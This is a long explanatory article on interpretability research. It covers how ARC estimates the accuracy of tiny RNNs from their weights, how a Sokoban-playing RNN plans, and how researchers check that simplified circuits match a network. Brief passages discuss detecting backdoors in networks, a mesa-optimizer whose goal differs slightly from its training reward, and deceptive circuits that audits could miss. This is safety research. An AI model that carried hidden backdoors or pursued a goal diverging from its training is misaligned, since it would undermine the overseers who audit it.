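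The team also trained a version to answer questions about unusual patterns in the weights, and used its answers to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. This version had seen no backdoors in training, but it could catch 94% of networks with the simplest kind while wrongly flagging 20% of clean ones. Kabra and colleagues say it detects statistical signs of a backdoor, not the mechanism, so an auditor would still have to find the trigger and work out what it does.

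## How large a network can be fully explained

Primozic wrote equivalent programs for the simplest bonsai graphs but understood only half of the graph that selected logic gates. It isn't obvious when such an account becomes a full explanation, so we need to define the term before asking how large a network people can explain. ARC applies a strict definition to AlgZoo, whose RNNs and transformers have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. By that definition, the largest network its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

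### Estimating accuracy without running the network

ARC has spent the most time on RNNs that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. A network reads n numbers, one per step:

h₀ = 0

hₜ = ReLU(Whₜ₋₁ + Vxₜ)

scores = Uhₙ

W, V and U are the recurrent, input and output weights, and there are no biases. The inputs are random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The network produces output only after the last number, when it gives each position a score. Its answer is the position with the highest score.

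To explain why such a network performs well, ARC wants a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, which is derived from the weights instead of measured on examples. A mechanistic estimate can be bad. For example, if a network chooses among ten positions, estimating 10% takes no analysis. ARC therefore judges estimates in two ways.

One measure is mean squared error against compute, which compares a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy with random sampling. A single run of the 432-weight network takes about 2,900 multiplications. Running it on 100 random lists typically measures its accuracy to within 2.1 percentage points, and running it on 10,000 lists to within 0.21 points. To match sampling, a mechanistic estimate has to get at least as close with the same amount of calculation. Someone who always guessed 95% would do very well on this network by luck, so a method has to match sampling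 on average over many networks. Adding noise to one network's weights produces many networks with little computation. The noise has to be large enough to change the accuracy noticeably, and the test is repeated on each noisy copy.

The other is surprise accounting, which counts coincidences in bits. A fact that had one chance in 2ᵏ of being true by luck counts as k bits. The total includes every apparent coincidence the explanation relies on, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy given the explanation. ARC calls an explanation a full understanding if this total is no larger than the bits of optimization used to select the network. Training can produce only a limited number of coincidences, so an explanation that needs more of them is missing a reason why they occur together.

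For example, an explanation that consists of a million separate checks, each with an even chance of failing, requires a million bits. The 432 weights, at 32 bits each, hold only 13,824 bits, and training can't have put in more than that.

### Ten weights

The smallest network that ARC analyses has two neurons, p and q, and reads two numbers. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the network only has to compare them.

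ARC first rescales the neurons, which is an exact rewrite, to make the input weights 1 and −1. It is easiest to begin with a version that ARC built by hand, in which every other weight is also 1 or −1:

p₁ = ReLU(x₁), q₁ = ReLU(−x₁)

p₂ = ReLU(q₁ − p₁ + x₂) = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

q₂ = ReLU(p₁ − q₁ − x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The score for the first position is p₂ − q₂, and the score for the second is q₂ − p₂. Only p₂ is positive when the first number is smaller, and only q₂ is positive when the second is smaller, so this version always gives the higher score to the position of the smaller number, which is the right answer.

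The trained network's weights have the same signs but different sizes. Each neuron's weight on its own old value is at most 1 in size, and its weight on the other neuron's old value is at least 1. Suppose these weights are −0.8 and 1.2, the output weights are still 1 and −1, and the first number is 1:

| Second number | p₂ | q₂ | q₂ − p₂ | Position chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Second |
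| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Second |
| 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | First |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | First |

In the top and bottom rows only one neuron is active, and any weights within the limits above would give the right answer. In the middle rows both neurons are active, and q₂ − p₂ equals (0.8 + 1.2)x₁ − 2x₂. The answer is right because 0.8 and 1.2 happen to add up to 2. If the 1.2 were 1.201, the network would be wrong whenever the second number was between 1 and 1.0005 times the first.

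The trained network behaves the same way. It has three linear regions (sets of inputs on which the calculation is a weighted sum) when the first number is positive and three when it is negative. The answer is always right in four of the six regions. In the other two, where the numbers are close together, the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ match to about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

If x₁ and x₂ are the coordinates of a point, the network errs only in two thin wedges along the line x₁ = x₂, each with an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. Pairs of normally distributed numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the combined angle of the wedges divided by 2π, or about 1 in 12,868. This calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

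This is ARC's tally of the surprise:

| What the explanation checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of all ten weights, and whether each recurrent weight is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four easy regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients match to one part in 2¹¹ in the other two regions | 22 |
| What remains surprising about the accuracy | About 0 |
| Total | About 40 |

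Rescaling adds no bits to the total, because it works on any weights. The sizes of the recurrent weights already determine the four comparisons in the second row, so the total could arguably be 36 bits instead of 40. More than half of the bits come from the close matches, which training probably had to produce to make the network so accurate. ARC's researchers think 40 bits is plausibly about how much information training put into the network, and they are fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

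This analysis would be more useful to an auditor than an error rate because it identifies the inputs on which the network fails, which are near-ties. It covers every possible pair of numbers, not just normally distributed ones.

### Thirty-two weights

The same approach soon becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The 432-weight network applies ReLU 160 times per list, so there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns of active and inactive neurons, although many may be impossible.

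Even at 32 weights, ARC didn't consider checking each region separately good enough. Jacob Hilton's notes on this network use approximate symmetries instead. If two groups of regions are nearly mirror images, one calculation can cover both, which saves computation and reduces the surprise. Hilton produced two estimates that use different symmetries and amounts of compute. They roughly match the efficiency of sampling, but it is less clear than in the ten-weight case that they amount to a full understanding.

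| Weights | Neurons | Numbers read | Accuracy | Accuracy of handmade version | Estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Much better |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | About equal |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | None yet |

In all three cases, the researchers learned enough from the trained network to build a more accurate one by hand, but they could not explain the largest of the trained networks.

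### A running maximum in the 432-weight network

With too many regions to check, ARC looked for neurons with a recognizable job. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 turned out to depend almost entirely on each other and the input. With their weights rounded, they follow these rules, where x is the current input and the values on the right are from the previous step:

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

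Neither value can be negative, so the first ReLU has no effect. If the old total is s = n₂ + n₄, the new total is s + ReLU(x − s), which is x if x is larger than s, and s otherwise. The sum of the two neurons is therefore the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 holds the maximum from before the latest input, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest input raised it.

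Three more neurons build on this pair:

new n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x)

new n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

new n₁ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

Here is a run on four numbers:

| Input | n₂ | n₄ | n₆ | n₇ | n₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The last row can be read by adding the latest input, 0.3, to each of the last three values. Neuron 7 then gives 1.2, the maximum of all four numbers. Neuron 6 also gives 1.2, the maximum without the previous input, 0.7. Neuron 1 gives 0.7, the maximum without the 1.2 from two steps back. Neurons 6 and 1 therefore compute leave-one-out maxima, each ignoring one particular input.

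These maxima are useful for the task because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest, while leaving out any other number doesn't change it. Together, the ten maxima show where the largest number is and how large the second-largest is, but not where the second-largest is, so a network also needs some record of when that number arrived.

ARC's handmade network computes all ten leave-one-out maxima with 22 neurons and uses them to reach 99% accuracy. Because the running maximum starts at 0, these features cannot represent the second-largest number when it is negative. With ten numbers, that happens in 11 of the 1,024 sign combinations, about 1%, which may account for most of the errors.

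### Where the explanation stops

This covers five of the 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, so ARC can't separate them into small groups in the same way. ARC also hasn't matched most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handmade network, which has six more neurons and may solve the task differently.

The rounded weights are another problem. Suppose neurons 2 and 4 multiplied their old total by 0.98 at each step instead of keeping all of it. A maximum of 1.2 in the first position would shrink to 1.0 by the tenth step, and a later input of 1.05 would wrongly replace it. The real deviations may be smaller, but the explanation omits them, and ARC notes that they matter more in neurons that build on several others. An estimate of how often the network fails must include these deviations because they may cause many of the failures.

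ARC expects that a successful estimate would have to combine this search for recognizable features with the region-by-region method and be mostly automated. For most of the larger AlgoZoo models, ARC would consider such an estimate a major research breakthrough, even if the estimate only matched sampling.

### Two attempts by readers

Two people took up the challenge on LessWrong. One, a commenter on ARC's post, found that the recurrent part of the input to each of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 was close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depended on how long ago the largest had arrived. This formula explained 99.2% of the variation, though only about 95% in some subsets of the data. The commenter had only partly worked out how the network's weights produce this behaviour and hadn't yet explained how the network tracks the position of the second-largest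 number.

Martin Keane found a possible explanation for how the network tracks positions. After a number arrives, its trace in the hidden state moves along a spiral, turning a little at each step. The final angle indicates how long ago the number arrived, and the output weights convert that angle into scores for the positions. A correction about a quarter of the size distinguishes the largest number from the second-largest.

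Keane also set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, and accuracy rose to 100%. The network's errors therefore come from interference by the other eight inputs. Disabling almost any neuron badly damaged accuracy, so pruning would help little.

Someone replied asking Keane to turn the analysis into an estimate of the accuracy, which would require deducing these patterns from the weights instead of observing them in runs. Keane made some progress by working out which ReLUs are active after each pair of inputs, since the remaining steps are then linear and can be multiplied into a single table. But each pair of positions needs its own table, and the simplification works only when the other inputs are zero, where the network makes no errors. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate that meets ARC's challenge.

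### The 2026 contest used different networks

ARC ran a public contest in 2026 on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) rather than on AlgZoo. An MLP passes its input through a stack of layers once and has no memory. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* asks for algorithms that estimate the average output of untrained MLPs with random weights. ARC plans to develop good methods for random networks first, and then find out how to adapt them as training changes the weights. It describes estimation as challenging even for tiny trained networks.

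The contest networks were much larger than AlgZoo's. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, gives the sizes in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*:

| | Neurons per layer | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.1 million |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 16.8 million |

Random networks can be easier to explain than small trained ones because their average behaviour is regular. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC describes a method that estimates a network's average output without running it. The method is more accurate than sampling if the layers are wide, but it fails as the number of layers grows. This suggests it would work poorly on RNNs, since each time step acts like another layer. The 432-weight network is in effect ten layers deep and only 16 neurons wide.

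The contest entries had the same difficulty with depth. ARC had strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, but AIcrowd reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The organizers then made the networks wider and shallower to give other methods a better chance. Phase 2 closed to submissions on 17 October 2026.

Nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimate can always match sampling. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that it can, at any computational budget, given suitable advice about the network's structure. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic estimate can always do strictly better than sampling.

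Their measure adds up the expected squared error over all budgets. For sampling, the error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so the total is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic method always keeps the total finite. Hilton and colleagues found methods that do so for several problems, such as estimating how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a formal version of the conjecture, and they verified it in Lean, a proof checker. The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, and they consider it only slight evidence against that principle.

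### Is this standard too strict for an audit?

An auditor who wants only the average accuracy of the 432-weight network does not need a mechanistic estimate, because a computer can run the network on 10,000 random lists almost instantly. ARC's researchers want mechanistic estimates for failures that are too rare to find by sampling.

*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte et al., 2025) considers a scheme in which a detector labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. One process searches for the kinds of input that most often lead to catastrophic outputs, while another trains the model to produce fewer of them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how mechanistic estimates could support such training. Researchers would monitor training for new structure, use it to improve an estimate of the probability of catastrophic failure, and optimize the model to lower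 that probability, all without needing an example of the failure.

For rare failures, matching the accuracy of sampling is a weak test at small budgets. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million. An estimate from 1,000 samples has an expected squared error of about 10⁻⁹, while always answering "zero" has a squared error of 10⁻¹², a thousand times smaller. Sampling becomes more accurate than always answering "zero" only after about a million runs. An estimate that matches sampling is therefore informative about rare failures only if it also does so at very large budgets.

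The standard is too strict for narrower questions. An auditor might ask whether the other neurons can disturb the running maximum in neurons 2 and 4. The connecting weights are close to zero, so the auditor may be able to bound the disturbance without explaining what the other neurons do. Similarly, Keane's experiment shows something about when the network fails, although it gives no error rate.

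A mechanistic estimate also doesn't have to be readable. A program could calculate a network's accuracy correctly from millions of intermediate values, and nobody who looked at them would learn how the network works. ARC accepts this and says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach. Conversely, someone with a readable graph can understand the network's general method without knowing how often it goes wrong. Partial accounts like this now exist for much larger recurrent networks.

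### How a Sokoban network plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Planning ahead helps because boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that an RNN trained on the game represents a plan that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. It also found that the RNN sometimes moves in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

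*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) went on to explain how the network makes the plan. The network has three recurrent layers that each run three times per move. Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square of the board. On the 10-by-10 boards used in training, the 96 channels hold 9,600 numbers.

The researchers looked at every channel and labelled the ones they could interpret. They then checked some of the labels by changing a channel's values to try to make the agent choose a different move:

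| What the channels represent | Channels | Changes that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Future path of a box | 20 | 86.3% |
| Future path of the agent | 10 | 53.2% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Next move, copied to every square | 4 | 99.7% |
| Paths in two or more directions | 29 | |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 | |
| No label | 21 | |

The score for the agent's path is lower partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

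A path channel stands for one direction. A high value in the "right" channel means that a box on that square should go right. The network builds a path in four stages:

1. Weights that read the screen mark the first few squares of a path near each box and target.
2. Other weights extend these marks by a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend straight lines more strongly than turns.
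3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path that leads nowhere and erase it.
4. If two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

The team tested this account by changing the weights. When they removed the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both paths stayed active. When they strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They also found the same mechanisms in four other networks trained from different starting points.

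From this account, an auditor could learn that the plan contains no estimate of a path's length, even though the agent received a small penalty for each step during training. The network usually takes the shorter path because that path tends to connect first, and the researchers used this fact to make it take the longer of two paths. Taufeeque and colleagues consider the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal search, and note that its goal differs slightly from the training reward.

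By ARC's standard, this isn't an explanation of the network's performance, since nobody has used it to calculate how many levels the network solves. More than a fifth of the channels have no label, and the researchers describe their work as partial. They could still explain much more of this network's method than ARC could for its 16 neurons, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. This network is easier to explain partly because it applies the same small tables of weights at every square, so a reader who understands how a path grows by one square understands it for the whole board. Readers can also view its channels as maps of the game. The 16 neurons have no such layout, and nearly every one has to be understood separately.

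### A small controller behind a larger network

In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) present a recurrent network that steers a car with 19 neurons and 253 connections. The network is small enough to draw on one page, and they argue that it is more interpretable than driving networks orders of magnitude larger.

A convolutional network does most of the visual processing before the small graph begins. It turns the camera image into 32 numbers, which are the only input to the 19 neurons. If it produced the same 32 numbers for a shadow and a kerb, the neurons could not respond differently to them. An auditor could trace how the numbers affect the steering, but would need a separate explanation of what each one means and when it is wrong.

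## Checking that the graph still describes the network

A graph is useful to an auditor only if it still matches the trained network. There are three questions to ask about the match, and each needs its own check:

| Question | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Does the graph solve the task? | Its outputs with the right answers |
| Does it behave like the network? | Its outputs with the network's outputs |
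| Does it work like the network? | Its internal values with the network's internal values |

### When the graph is better than the network

Suppose a trained network gets 1% of inputs wrong, and pruning deletes whatever causes the mistakes. The graph then solves the task perfectly. Its 99% agreement with the network looks like high fidelity, even though it reproduces none of the network's mistakes.

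Primozic's clipping tests can't detect this because they never run the network. To detect it, one could run the network and the graph on the same inputs and count their agreement separately on the inputs the network gets wrong. This takes many inputs if mistakes are rare. At one mistake per 10,000 inputs, a million random inputs yield only about 100 mistakes to compare.

Some fidelity scores have the same weakness. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, score a circuit as

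(C − E) / (M − E)

where M is the full model's performance, C is the circuit's and E is that of an empty baseline. If E is 0, M is 2 and C is 2.2, the score is 1.1. A score above 1 means that the circuit outperforms the model, so it can't be an exact copy. Even a score of exactly 1 could come from a circuit that does better than the model on some inputs and worse on others. Accuracy is no evidence of origin either, since ARC built networks by hand that outperform its trained ones.

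Two networks can also give the same answers by different methods. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use the task of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains each number from 1 to n exactly once. One method sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, …, n. Another looks for duplicates. Both accept 3, 1, 2 and reject 1, 2, 2. Sun and Toneva wrote six such methods as transformers and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. They scored how hard it was to tell two groups of models apart by their hidden values, from 0 to 1, with higher meaning harder. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods.

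An auditor should care about the method because two methods that agree on familiar inputs may fail on different unfamiliar ones. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that more than one circuit can generally reproduce the same behaviour.

### What random tests prove

If a graph has an error rate of p, the chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so if the graph passes all n tests, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. In *Growing Sparse Computational Graphs with RNNs*, Primozic describes tens of thousands of random tests. With 30,000 passes, the bound is about 1 in 10,000.

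That can be a high error rate for a recurrent network. If every step had an independent chance of failure equal to the bound, long runs would fail this often:

| Steps passed | Upper bound per step | Chance that a 1,000-step run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Steps in an RNN usually aren't independent. A wrong value can stay in memory and spoil the rest of the run, or a small error can grow until it causes a failure at step 900. It is therefore safer to count each run as one test. If 3,000 separate runs of 1,000 steps all pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 per run. This takes the same three million steps as the last row of the table and gives the same result without assuming that the steps within a run are independent.

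The bound also assumes that nobody used the tests to choose the graph. A clipping search tries several versions and keeps one that passes, so it has several chances to accept a bad version by luck. If it tries 15 versions, a safe bound is ln(15/0.05)/n, or about 5.7/n. For 30,000 tests, that is about 1 in 5,300 instead of 1 in 10,000. Testing the chosen graph on new inputs restores the tighter bound.

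### Inputs that random tests miss

All these bounds apply only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Consider a network that adds two binary numbers, starting with the lowest bits. It has to hold a carry whenever the next pair of bits contains exactly one 1, which happens half the time in random inputs. A random test therefore makes it hold a given carry through 50 such pairs in a row only about once in 10¹⁵ tries. If the stored carry faded after 50 steps, the network would pass practically any random test but fail to add 1 to a number made of sixty 1s.

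Tests should therefore include inputs that stress a particular piece of memory, such as very long delays, the deepest nesting and sequences much longer than those in training. Researchers can find such inputs by reading the graph. For example, OpenAI's researchers read a bracket-counting circuit and predicted that unmatched brackets in a comment would cause errors in the full model. Invalid inputs also need separate tests. The training data for Primozic's bracket network, for example, contained no unmatched closing brackets.

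### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured how much a simplified model's fidelity depends on the inputs. They trained small two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to depth 10. The models had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets. Separate test sets of 20,000 strings each covered familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets, new arrangements, and deeper nesting.

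The team then simplified the second layer's attention, which finds the most recent unmatched bracket by comparing vectors from different positions. One simplification kept only the few directions in which these vectors varied most across 1,000 training strings. Another grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each one with its cluster's centre, much as automaton extraction does with hidden states.

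With only four directions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied the simplified model would have expected the original to generalize worse than it did.

A third simplification, which gave all the attention to the best-matching position instead of spreading it over several, had the opposite fault. It was faithful to the original on familiar and new arrangements, but slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, where the original got about 75% right. A simplification can therefore pass one test on unfamiliar inputs and fail another.

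The gap also appeared in larger models, with four layers of four attention heads each, that predicted the next character of code. The team trained them on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go as well. In one case, simplifying a single head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for the other languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because the next bracket in real code can often be predicted from nearby text.

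Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations. Directions and clusters chosen from training strings may leave out features that matter only on other inputs. Some important features may also vary little, so a method that keeps the largest variations drops them. In the bracket models, the simplified version seemed to keep whether the depth was odd or even but lose finer detail. Adding unusual inputs to the data used for simplification would help with the first problem but not necessarily the second. Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time, and suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger gaps.

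Later work on language models supports the warning. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure, and found a circuit for each variant. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one circuit worked on the other variant, and in seven pairs neither did. One of the tasks is to name what is in a particular box, given a list of objects and the boxes they are in. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

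But testing on more varied inputs doesn't show that there is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues also searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of additions and box questions. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on the additions and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit for additions alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, so the combined circuit probably contained two mechanisms that a reader could mistake for one.

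Barez and colleagues raise the same concern about audits for deception. If researchers find no deceptive circuit in a simplified model, the original may still contain one.

### Changing a value inside the network

To check whether the graph computes its outputs the same way as the network, a researcher can change a value in the graph and the matching value in the network, then see whether the outputs still agree. For example, a network might read two streams of bits, a and b, and output the parity of all the bits so far. A candidate graph stores the parity of stream a in P and the parity of stream b in Q, and outputs P XOR Q. The network stores only T, the parity of both streams together. The graph and the network give the same outputs for every input, so testing outputs alone cannot distinguish them.

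*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes the usual test, an interchange intervention. It runs both systems on two inputs, copies one stored value from one run into the other, and lets the calculation continue. Suppose somebody thinks that T in the network plays the role of P:

| | P | Q | Graph's output | T | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on a = 0, b = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
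| Run on a = 1, b = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First run, with P and T from the second | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The outputs now differ, so T does not play the role of P. The outputs agree for eight of the 16 possible choices of the two pairs of input bits. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this share, here 50%, as its measure of fidelity and calls it interchange intervention accuracy.

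When copying an RNN's hidden state from one run into another, it is important to copy only part of it. Copying all of it after step 10 has the same effect as feeding in the first ten symbols of one sequence followed by the rest of the other. This is just an ordinary run, so we learn nothing from it that we couldn't learn from output tests. A neuron may also be important only at certain steps. *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* (2026) disables parts of an RNN during chosen windows of time to find out when they affect its behaviour.

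Each node in a bonsai graph corresponds to a neuron, so it is easy to choose which values to swap. A program or state diagram needs a map from combinations of neurons to variables, and people often train this map to make the test succeed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network can pass the test as an implementation of any algorithm. With such maps, they got perfect intervention scores from language models with random weights.

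*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple maps can mislead too. It describes a hypothetical language model in which a value n controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, and an added neuron g records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. The verb is plural when n is positive, and g is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". For both "The man" and "The woman", n is −0.5, so the verb is "is".

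We now use a map with two new variables, u = g + n and v = g − n. The first sentence has u = −1.5 and v = −0.5, while the second has u = 0.5. Copying u from the second sentence into the first gives u = 0.5 and v = −0.5. Converting back gives n = (u − v)/2 = 0.5, so the verb becomes "are". In this test, the model appears to use gender to choose between singular and plural, although g has no effect on anything. Sutter and Yao's team found similar false features in trained models, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

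Passing an intervention test is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, to show that the graph describes the network. A misleading pass is less likely when the map is fixed in advance, as it is for a bonsai graph or for the known mixtures of neurons in an exact rewrite. A failure isn't always serious, because copied values can create a combination that the network never reaches in ordinary use.

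### Checking every case

If the network and the graph both have a small number of states, a computer can prove that their outputs always agree. The method is to run them together and list every pair of states that they can reach. Here it is for the two-neuron parity network with hidden vector (u, v) and its two-state diagram:

| Diagram's state | Network's vector | Both output | Next pair on reading 0 | Next pair on reading 1 |
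|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | (0, 0) | 0 | Even, (0, 0) | Odd, (1, 0) |
| Odd | (1, 0) | 1 | Odd, (1, 0) | Even, (2, 1) |
| Even | (2, 1) | 0 | Even, (0, 0) | Odd, (1, 0) |

Every next pair is already in the table, and the outputs match in every row. Checking these six transitions therefore proves that the diagram agrees with the network on strings of every length, which no number of random tests could prove.

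The table becomes too large when both systems store many bits. Two graphs with 20 bits of memory each could have up to 2⁴⁰ pairs of states, about a trillion. A SAT solver can often avoid listing them. For graphs whose values are all binary, a researcher writes both calculations as logical formulas, adds the condition that the outputs differ, and uses the solver to search for an input that satisfies all of these constraints. The solver either returns a counterexample or proves that none exists.

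A formula that covers 20 steps proves nothing about step 21, so covering every length requires a rule that connects the graph's memory to the network's. For the graph with P and Q and the network with T, the rule is T = P XOR Q. It holds at the start, when all three are 0. The solver then looks for a step that begins with the rule true and either ends with it false or gives different outputs. It finds no such step among the 16 possible cases, which are set by P, Q and the two input bits, so the outputs agree at every step. The two systems still work differently, which only the intervention test revealed.

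*Sparse trinary weighted RNNs as a path to better language model interpretability* notes that SAT solvers may struggle with millions of edges. Bonsai graphs have far fewer. The bigger obstacle is that a trained network usually stores continuous values, so a binary formula describes only its rounded version. A solver can prove that merging two nodes in the rounded graph was harmless, but it can't prove that rounding the values was harmless.

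### The proof of the MIPS adder

The MIPS adder shows the same gap between a simplified version and its source network. Michaud and colleagues translated their extracted Python program for binary addition into Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover. They added a loop invariant, a statement that must hold before and after every step. Their invariant was that the stored carry has the right value given the previous two bits and the previous output. Dafny confirmed the invariant and then proved that the program's result always equals the ordinary sum.

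The paper says the program correctly adds any binary numbers, but the verified code accepts only numbers of exactly ten bits. Both that code and the addition it is compared with drop the final carry. The statement about the carry doesn't depend on the length, so a proof for longer numbers seems feasible. There are only 1,048,576 pairs of ten-bit numbers, so a computer could test them all.

More importantly for an auditor, the proof contains none of the RNN's weights, so it doesn't show that the RNN adds correctly. The evidence for that is the RNN's perfect score on 65,536 test examples. For a network chosen in advance, this score would put the error rate below about 1 in 22,000. But MIPS searched many networks for one with a perfect score, so the true bound is weaker. Running the RNN on all 1,048,576 pairs of ten-bit numbers would show whether it adds them all correctly.

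### A proof about a tanh network

*Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (Anselmi, 2026) proves the stronger result that certain tanh RNNs add binary numbers of any length without error. These networks have two, three or four hidden values, and the proof works directly with those continuous values. The network with two, h₁ and h₂, is the most relevant here because its weights came from training.

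At each step the network reads one bit of each number, lowest first. Let S be the sum of the two bits, which is 0, 1 or 2. The network uses its old hidden values only in one combination, Z = −0.4h₁ − 0.25h₂. It then computes

new h₁ = tanh(0.25S + Z − 0.7)

new h₂ = tanh(−2.25S − 8.75Z + 3.5)

Y = 4h₁ + h₂ + 1

where Y uses the new values. The output bit is 1 if Y is positive and 0 if it is negative.

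Anselmi picks two separate intervals for Z. Values from −0.058 to 0.015 mean that there is no carry, and values from 0.21 to 0.283 mean that there is one. The proof takes every Z in each interval, tries all three values of S, and calculates where the new Z can end up:

| Old carry | S | New Z | New carry | Y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.0115 to 0.0061 | 0 | At most −0.38 | 0 |
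| 0 | 1 | −0.0487 to −0.0380 | 0 | At least 0.07 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.2150 to 0.2760 | 1 | At most −0.47 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.0510 to −0.0351 | 0 | At least 0.11 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2262 to 0.2766 | 1 | At most −0.47 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2164 to 0.2443 | 1 | At least 0.05 | 1 |

Anselmi checks both the ends of the intervals and the points where the slope is zero. The two parts of Z can change in opposite directions, so Z can be larger or smaller inside an interval than at either end.

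All six rows follow the rules of binary addition, and the new Z always lies inside one of the two intervals. If the hidden values start at zero, Z starts at 0, which is in the "no carry" interval. After each step Z is again in the correct interval, so the same table applies to the next step, and the six cases are enough for numbers of any length.

The new Z also stays at least 0.005 away from the ends of its interval. An error smaller than this, such as a rounding error, can't push Z out of the interval, and the next step brings Z back inside the same limits. Errors therefore don't build up as they can in a running sum. Casey's theorem requires this kind of separation of a robust network, and here the separation has been proved rather than inferred from a diagram.

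### Is it still the trained network?

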